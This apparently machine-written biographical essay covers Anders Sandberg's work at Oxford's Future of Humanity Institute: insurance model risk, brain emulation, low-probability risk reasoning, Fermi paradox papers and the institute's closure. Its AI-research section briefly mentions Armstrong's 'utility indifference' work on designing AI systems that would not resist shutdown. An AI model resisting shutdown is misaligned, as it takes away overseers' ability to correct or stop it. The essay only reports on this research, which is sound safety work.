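# Anders Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2006 to 2024

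## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what was Sandberg's job there?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects: which catastrophes could end the species, what future technologies might do, and how to reason well about both. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist (someone who studies the brain using mathematical models), worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He also wrote its history in the institute's Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which is the source of most published figures for its funding and staffing.

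### Martin's money and two parent bodies

The founding money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who also wrote more than 100 books. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the university's largest gift up to then. A small part of it, enough to fund a few people for three years, reached Bostrom through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School. According to a story passed around the institute, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013, so the dinner story comes from second-hand memory.

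The founders announced on FHI's first website, in October 2005, that they meant to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Sandberg says that in practice they looked for important topics that other academics neglected, showed that progress was possible, and handed the topics on once a field had formed. This work was hard to fund because academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI started with none of these.

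At FHI, an existential risk meant a risk that humanity goes extinct early or permanently loses its long-term potential. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term outcomes. FHI's members did it from the start but adopted the word only in the later years. Exploratory engineering, which the engineer Eric Drexler pioneered, means using known physics and engineering to work out what a technology not yet built could at least achieve, since later engineers may well find a better design.

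FHI answered to two parts of the university, the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy. The School supplied money and a network of sister institutes with narrower subjects, among which FHI's task was to look for long-term, overarching questions. The School's director, Ian Goldin, also pressed for research that could change something outside academia. The Faculty employed the staff and ran the administration, so in the early years it controlled the hiring of researchers whom the School paid for. Philosophers from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and a grant had to reach a Faculty account before anyone could spend it.

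### How Sandberg got the job, and what the job was called

Sandberg received his doctorate from Stockholm University in 2003 with a thesis on attractor networks, simulated networks of neurons that store memories as stable patterns of activity. The topic fits both computer science, which is how the Faculty lists the degree, and computational neuroscience, which is how *Dr Anders Sandberg*, from the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, lists it. In 2004 and 2005 he was science producer for a travelling Swedish exhibition about the brain.

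He and Bostrom had also both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. This shared background probably mattered at least as much as Sandberg's neuroscience, since Bostrom wanted people who would work on questions without an established method. The interview took place in July 2005 in the Faculty's Ryle room. In his farewell essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg credits his success to his interdisciplinary knowledge and his ability to design websites, a skill "unheard of in the Oxford philosophy faculty at the time". He moved to Oxford in January 2006.

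Sandberg's first formal post was at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's neighbour in an office block named Littlegate House. The University of Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, lists him as a researcher there in 2006 and 2007, and as James Martin Research Fellow at FHI only from 2007. His own account has him "at FHI since 2006". The discrepancy is mostly about which group paid him, because the two shared offices and ran his first project together. The Faculty page adds the title of senior researcher on an insurance project from 2013, and those of Oxford Martin Senior Fellow and Senior FHI Fellow from 2016. The Oxford Martin School was already using "Senior Research Fellow" for him in November 2015. An undated expert directory, the University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Future'*, lists him as senior research fellow at both FHI and the School, with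 a further fellowship at Reuben College.

FHI hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of those who got a job there were offered an extension. He stayed for a little over 18 years without a permanent academic chair, paid from whatever funding the institute could find.

### Enhancement ethics for the European Union

The first big project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008. The European Union funded it through its Sixth Framework Programme for research. Miah (2006), in *Enhance Project*, announced the launch of the project's website in March 2006 and described a vast collaborative network covering all kinds of enhancement technology. The Oxford team, drawn from FHI and the Uehiro Centre, worked on cognitive enhancement, which is the use of drugs, devices or training to improve memory, attention and other mental abilities in healthy people. Sandberg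 ran the project's public outreach and online presence. In 2007 he also wrote its reports on definitions of enhancement, the available technologies and the ethical questions.

ENHANCE suited Sandberg, and the institute needed the money. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and Sandberg recalls that they felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, "just to pay the bills". Between November 2005 and July 2007, the group produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's mission, and that the range of topics raised worries about focus.

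The main grants that followed, with the sums from Sandberg's Final Report, were these:

| Funder | Years | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance models |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Unrestricted support |
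| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted support |

Sandberg says that up to 2016, 60% of FHI's funding came from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Because those shares add up to 100%, they must leave out the European money for ENHANCE and the $1.8m that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They therefore somewhat overstate the School's share, though it was still the dominant funder in FHI's first decade.

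### Why insurers can fail together

The Amlin project is the clearest case of a funder setting Sandberg's subject. Amlin sold reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced three years of funding for three full-time researchers and a project leader, under Bostrom's direction. Sandberg became a senior researcher on the project. According to MS Amlin's *Computer models*, he had known nothing about insurance until then.

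Insurers can't price rare disasters from their own records alone, because no company has enough hurricanes in them. They use catastrophe models, which estimate how often storms of each strength will strike and what damage they will do to insured buildings. Insurers use these estimates to set premiums and decide how much capital to keep. The models are expensive to build, which favours a few specialist vendors. INET Oxford's *preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* counts only three significant vendors, and many insurers use a single model.

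Suppose ten insurers cover the same coast, and any given model has a one in ten chance of badly underestimating a certain kind of storm. If each insurer has its own model and the errors are independent, then when the storm comes, one company fails on average, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, each company's risk and the average number of failures stay the same, but the chance that all ten fail rises to one in ten. Real insurers fall between these two cases. They cover different places and adjust the models' figures by judgement, but separately built models can still share mistakes because their makers fitted them to the same historical data.

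Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, adds human causes. People defer to models and share cognitive biases, and competition and regulation keep the number of models low. The main joint product, the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, covers these causes in detail. Regulators who must approve insurers' internal models may look hardest at those that give unexpected answers, so errors in the expected direction go uncorrected. An underwriting chief who can get risk figures on demand every day may stop reading the quarterly report in which an actuary explains the figures' limits.

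The working party's example of a shared blind spot is the 2011 floods in Thailand, which made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Catastrophe models had left out the losses that businesses suffer when their suppliers are flooded. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated its liability at £1.4 billion. A second example draws on earlier work by Sandberg and two colleagues on calculations of very small probabilities. Designers put the chance of a nuclear meltdown at around one in a million per reactor per year, but three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years suggest a rate closer to two in ten thousand. When a model gives a probability as small as the designers' figure, the more likely danger is that the model is wrong.

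Some 30 academics and practitioners contributed to the white paper, including people from the Bank of England and Standard & Poor's, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). Its practical product was a scorecard that let a firm compare its own practices with an ideal modelling process. The scorecard is a modest tool that grades practices but cannot measure how likely the market is to collapse. Sandberg wrote that the score mattered less than the investigation a firm had to do to reach it. His publication list also has three reports from 2016, on underwriters' biases, on how underwriters use models, and on how a wider variety of models would affect the market.

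FHI later passed the research to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET). A study from INET Oxford estimated that if four models were widely used instead of one, 20% more insurers would survive and the volume of uninsured risk would halve. In the Final Report, Sandberg calls the Amlin work useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute. He seems to have enjoyed it anyway, as Ough heard that he found the subject "ravishingly interesting".

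### The turn to AI, and the people who came

By then FHI's main focus had changed. Around 2010 its members began to wind down the enhancement work, partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and partly because other subjects seemed more urgent. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more intelligent than humans. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011.

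Sandberg's main co-authors joined the institute at different times. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was one of Bostrom's first choices. Nobody gives an exact date for his arrival, but he published a paper with Bostrom in 2006 and appears in a photograph taken at the institute in 2007. Sandberg says Stuart Armstrong came in 2011 as a technical AI safety researcher, but an FHI technical report in Armstrong's name dates from 2010, so he had some tie to the group before then. Sandberg says Drexler also joined in 2011, whereas Ough calls him "another early hire" and gives no year. Sandberg's date is safer because it is specific and comes from a colleague. Ough may only have meant early for an institute that lasted until 2024.

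The success of *Superintelligence* brought in donors who cared about the mission itself. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its 2018 grant was about three times what the School, Amlin and private donors had given in total during FHI's first decade, and was the largest donation in the Faculty's history at that time. Much of it stayed unspent because of limits on hiring, but FHI still grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, with desks throughout Littlegate House.

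As the institute turned to AI, Sandberg co-wrote papers on it but also kept publishing in neuroethics, the ethics of intervening in the brain, often with colleagues from the Uehiro Centre. His publications in the 2010s include work on drugs that might strengthen or dissolve romantic love, on enhancing jurors' memory, and on the hacking of brain implants. In FHI's last years he widened its macrostrategy research into his own programme, Grand Futures, to find the physical limits on what any civilisation could achieve and to estimate how far humanity is from them. The work draws on physics, game theory and especially cosmology, because the expansion of the universe limits how much matter a civilisation can ever reach. A book of the same name was still unpublished when the institute closed.

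### The generalist at the whiteboard

Sandberg's job had an informal side that his titles didn't reflect. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he calls himself a "magpie generalist", and colleagues treated him as one. In the morning, somebody often stopped him to explain an idea before he could reach his office. He was also one of FHI's most frequent voices in the British media on human enhancement, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and extraterrestrial life, and he advised a National Geographic television series and an exhibition at the Victoria and Albert Museum. Most of this account comes from Sandberg himself, in print or in interviews. Ough adds, less flatteringly, that the operations staff sometimes groaned at the researchers' whimsy, which included Sandberg's exercise on what music would be like with more than one dimension of time.

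His most lasting mark on the office was probably the whiteboards. When FHI moved to larger rooms downstairs in Littlegate House, around 2011, he insisted on more of them and got a central room with boards around 200 degrees of wall. He thought that meetings and emails interrupt people, while a large board in a shared room lets everyone see what the others are thinking about as they walk past. In his view, small boards get wiped too soon, and a board inside someone's office doesn't draw others in. He writes that a quick test calculation on a shared board would attract whoever was nearby, and sometimes the conversation grew into a long collaboration.

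## What did Sandberg work out with Bostrom, Ord, Armstrong and Drexler?

### Copying a brain without understanding it

In May 2007 FHI brought specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford for a two-day workshop on what it would take to copy a brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 130-page roadmap and the longest of Sandberg's joint works. Sandberg was the corresponding author, and the subject was close to his doctoral work on simulated networks of neurons.

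Whole brain emulation means copying the functional structure of a brain into software in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain would. An emulation must reproduce the internal causes of the brain's behaviour, while a simulation only has to produce the same outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

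Sandberg and Bostrom's central assumption is that engineers could build a working model of a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a complete list of the brain's small parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The running model would then reproduce the brain's memories and habits, whether or not anyone could explain how.

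The work has three steps: scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, a team would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are at most about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then translate the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimating how each one behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings so that it had something to sense and act on.

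How much computing power this takes depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom used a scale of eleven levels, from whole functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. The roadmap has these estimates for running a human brain in real time, with the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power:

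| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels and currents within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The two dates in each row differ because the supercomputer trend starts with more processing power per dollar and grows faster, tenfold every 3.7 years compared with every 6.4 years for ordinary machines. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower trend, that requires a budget of about a billion dollars, which they calculated brings the date forward by 19 years to 2049. The level 4 figure also seems to be wrong.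 Its inputs are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. Correcting it would delay the dates by four to six years.

All these dates are for hardware, but the larger doubt is about biology. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that it can be modelled at some level of detail without including anything finer. A program can imitate an old games console without modelling the currents in its chips because computers have this property, but turbulent fluids lack it, since tiny eddies can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has scale separation and said that emulation would fail if it doesn't. They also left open whether a microscope image of a synapse reveals enough about its chemistry to tell how it works.

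Progress since then has gone furthest in flies. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a map of the complete brain of a male fruit fly. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method could yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once, so researchers have little data for checking whether such a model works for the same reasons as the original brain.

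### When the safety argument is the weak point

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand (then also at FHI) and Sandberg asked what a reader should believe after seeing a calculation that a catastrophe is almost impossible. An error by a factor of ten matters far more in such a calculation than in a rough forecast, where it does little harm.

Their answer starts from the point that a risk report only gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that the reader wants is then

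P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. As an illustration, suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if it does. The first term is slightly under one in a billion. The second is one in 1,000 times one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

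One in 1,000 is, if anything, a lenient estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues sort the possible failures into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, since nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

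The three then turned to particle colliders, which some people feared could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow it. Physicists had put the risk from strange matter at under two in a billion per year for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, mainly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time without destroying the stars. But this calculation has about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step makes a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a gap in the reasoning in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year,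 but it depended on new assumptions that could also be wrong.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from flawed reasoning about the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, that risk has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They praised the latest safety analysis for using three independent lines of argument, each of which would still hold if the others failed. They still concluded that more analysis was needed, though they did not show that the collider was dangerous.

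The weak point of this reasoning is P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument is flawed, because a flaw in the argument is not evidence of danger. If the illustrative figure is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion, hardly more than the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use, but argue that a very low one needs its own justification. They also answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, they argue, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

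In legal scholarship, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their reasoning to collider safety. It recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole analysis, spoke at an FHI conference of odds below one in 10⁴⁰, though no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

### Six hours of sunlight

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of stars and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. Most discussions of it had considered only our own galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that this was too narrow, because a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, the main difference being that the journey would take longer.

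They made the case by exploratory engineering and designed the project as if humans would carry it out. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

The project begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power mines that throw material into orbit, where factories turn it into solar collectors, which beam more power back to the mines. Each cycle takes five years. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate mirrors and generators around the Sun that captures a large share of its light.

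The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams. As they point out, an acorn can weigh a gram, and it is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they use 500 tons, from a cautious and detailed design of 1980. The guns save the probe from carrying fuel to speed up, but it still needs fuel to stop, and that fuel has to slow down the rest of the fuel as well. The mass therefore rises steeply with speed. In their figures, the launch time is how long the swarm would need to supply the energy for all the probes:

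| Rocket for braking | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

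The fusion probes need the most energy, about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, and give the paper its title. The universe is expanding, so slow probes never catch up with the distant galaxies and faster ones can reach more of them. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations would reach nearly every star that anyone from Earth could ever reach.

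If humans could do this, so could others, and many have had time. Armstrong and Sandberg ran the same equations backwards and found that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set off two billion years ago. With a speed of 99% of light speed and a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. Any explanation of why nobody has settled the Milky Way therefore has to cover possible settlers from millions of other galaxies as well as our own.

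One common explanation is that advanced aliens don't want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this would have to be true of every faction in every civilisation. Some groups would want to spread and others to escape their rulers, and rulers who wanted to prevent an escape might have to occupy the galaxies first. This reply seems right, but it is a guess about alien politics and much less solid than the energy calculation.

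Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as the most vulnerable assumptions in their engineering. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit an unshielded probe with roughly the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes must set off for one to survive the longest journey, and round this up to 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so with ten times as much dust, the same formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Shielding, which their design leaves out, might help.

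### Why an empty sky need not be a surprise

Armstrong and Sandberg set up their puzzle by estimating that the Milky Way would have hundreds of intelligent species even if only one world in a billion produced intelligent life. Five years later, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that this familiar kind of estimate creates the puzzle. All three wrote the text, and Sandberg also reviewed the literature and ran the simulations.

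The standard tool is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. f_l is the share of these planets on which life begins, f_i is the share of planets with life on which it becomes intelligent, and f_c is the share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. L is the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor, which treats every guess as certain.

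Sandberg and colleagues show the effect with a toy example. The chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that makes 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the runs. The average is still 100, because a few runs in which most factors are high produce very large numbers of civilisations. In half of the runs the expected number is below about nine, since a few low factors are enough to make the product small.

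For the real equation, they first drew each factor at random from the values that other researchers had published. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, which is by far the largest for how easily life begins, because nobody knows how the first self-copying molecules arose or how much suitable material was available. Sandberg and colleagues let this factor vary over about 200 powers of ten. The average number of civilisations per galaxy was then 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

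All this comes before taking the silent sky into account. Looking up and seeing nobody should raise the probability that we are alone, by an amount that depends on how much the silence rules out:

| Evidence considered | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signal from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

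The figures in the first row depend heavily on how Sandberg and colleagues modelled the rate at which life begins. They centred it on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. A curve that wide puts about 42% of its weight on rates below one in ten billion, so a large chance of an empty universe is nearly built in. They reply that moving the centre up by ten powers of ten changes little, and that the published estimates, which don't use this curve, also leave a substantial chance that we are alone. These replies support the general claim that an empty sky is unsurprising more than they support the specific figure of 38%.

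Another criticism is that the factors may not be independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that strong enough correlations between the factors affect what our failure to detect alien civilisations implies about humanity's prospects. For example, life could spread from one planet to its neighbours, or a burst of gamma rays could sterilise a whole region. Sandberg and colleagues modelled both cases and found only a modest effect.

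The 2018 result weakens the conclusion of *Eternity in six hours* but doesn't affect its engineering. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that their calculation weakened the explanation that we are the first or only civilisation, because intelligent life would have to be many orders of magnitude rarer than people had thought. But including 388 million more galaxies multiplies the number of possible origins by less than a billion, or nine powers of ten. That is small compared with an uncertainty of 200 powers of ten, so life could easily be that rare. If travel between galaxies is possible, the absence of visitors is stronger evidence that we are alone, and needs no further explanation.

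The silence of the sky is also weak evidence about whether humanity is doomed. Some writers had feared that the sky is silent because civilisations tend to destroy themselves. When Sandberg and his colleagues updated their estimates to account for the silence, the median estimate of the share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of two at most. The silence mostly lowers the estimate that was least certain to begin with. This would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence to less than seven powers of ten.

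### A small part in the AI research

Others led most of FHI's work on AI safety and governance. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* lists Armstrong as sole author of the institute's 2010 report on "utility indifference", an approach to designing AI systems that would not resist being shut down. Sandberg co-wrote a 2012 paper with both of them on "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions. He and Bostrom also ran a small poll at FHI's AI conference in January 2011, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). They asked when machines would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. A survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence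 had produced somewhat earlier dates, with a median of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by being mistaken for a human in conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were few and self-selected, so the poll is mainly useful as a record of what people close to the institute expected at the time. They also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

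## Why did Oxford close the institute?

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, and four years later it had closed. The Faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, many of its staff left over the next three years, and the Faculty then decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained. The main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
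| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior researcher, resigns |
| January 2023 | Bostrom apologises for an old email, and the university suspends him |
| August 2023 | The university clears him |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave the dates of the freeze, the contract decision and the closure in a short statement that Ord posted on its website. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in November 2024, is the fullest outside account. Ough interviewed Bostrom and other former staff, but the chair of the Faculty declined to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions with a statement it had already issued. Almost all public information about the freeze therefore comes from people who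 worked at FHI.

### How the freeze emptied the institute

According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough attributes it to the university and dates it to late 2020. He writes that it shocked the staff, although some had anticipated it. In 2019, staff had held a brainstorming session on what might destroy FHI. A participant told Ough that many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

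A hiring ban hurt FHI unusually badly because its staff turned over so quickly. If 40 people have three-year contracts and the institute extends its usual 30% of them, only 12 are left after three years without new hires. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". FHI had money to hire, since much of the 2018 grant was still unspent. The Faculty allowed some negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

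FHI's largest team, the AI governance programme, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Allan Dafoe had set up the programme in 2017 because even a technically safe AI system would need institutions to make sure people used it safely. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. The institute was also losing the people who kept it running. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. In the same year, FHI lost the ability to update its website.

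### The case against the Faculty

Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a joke unit of measurement, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That many emails were needed to get one small grant into an account where FHI could spend it, after both the funder and the university had approved it. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, Carrick Flynn, a former FHI staff member, concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He said he had dealt with the 308 emails himself and that the number was no exaggeration.

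The story is good evidence that the two administrations worked together badly, but weaker evidence about why Oxford closed the institute. A slow office has no obvious reason to shut an institute down, and someone in that office presumably had to deal with many of the same emails.

The delays also affected FHI's research. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there during the first wave of the pandemic, wanted to expand it to give medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Philanthropists offered the money, but some of it would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford. The university found it too difficult to accept such a grant, so the expansion never happened.

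Bostrom emphasizes a difference of culture more. He spoke of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. He told Ough that the Faculty thinks in terms of permanent subjects. It hires someone to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires 40 years later, it hires another. FHI wanted to be able to change its subjects quickly. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the Faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". The gap widened as donors attached fewer conditions to their money, because FHI then had less need to write conventional papers.

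Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty or the university meant the freezes to stifle FHI's work, and several said that relations got worse when a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. Both claims come only from FHI staff. The closest outside support comes from an academic in another department, who had the impression that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. FHI's growth could also explain why relations got worse around 2018. That year it received its largest grant and launched both a scholarship scheme for doctoral students and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two-year posts. The Faculty's work on FHI's behalf must have grown quickly, regardless of who chaired the Faculty.

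Sandberg's explanation in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* depends less on anyone's hostility. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, a hard mass of old institutions built on top of one another, with small holes where colourful fish can hide and thrive. FHI was a fish that grew too big for its hole, so it either became easy prey or had to enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. This fits the timing better than suffocation does, because FHI had struggled with university administration since its early years, but the freeze came only when the institute was near its largest.

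### What Oxford has said

The university explained the closure publicly in three sentences. In the version the Oxford Times printed, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also recognised FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue this work. The statement contains no criticism of FHI and no mention of the freeze.

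Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Only Bostrom has reported this, though Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg's account lends it some support, since he blames the unspent grant money partly on the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring.

A lack of capacity is a good explanation for the hiring freeze in 2020 but a weaker one for the closure in 2024, when FHI was much smaller, although the loss of its own operations staff may have left the Faculty with more of the work. Ough's book reports that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. This is harder to reconcile with a lack of capacity, since the Faculty evidently had room for a new group on a related subject,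 though perhaps not for one as large or as difficult as FHI.

### FHI's share of the blame

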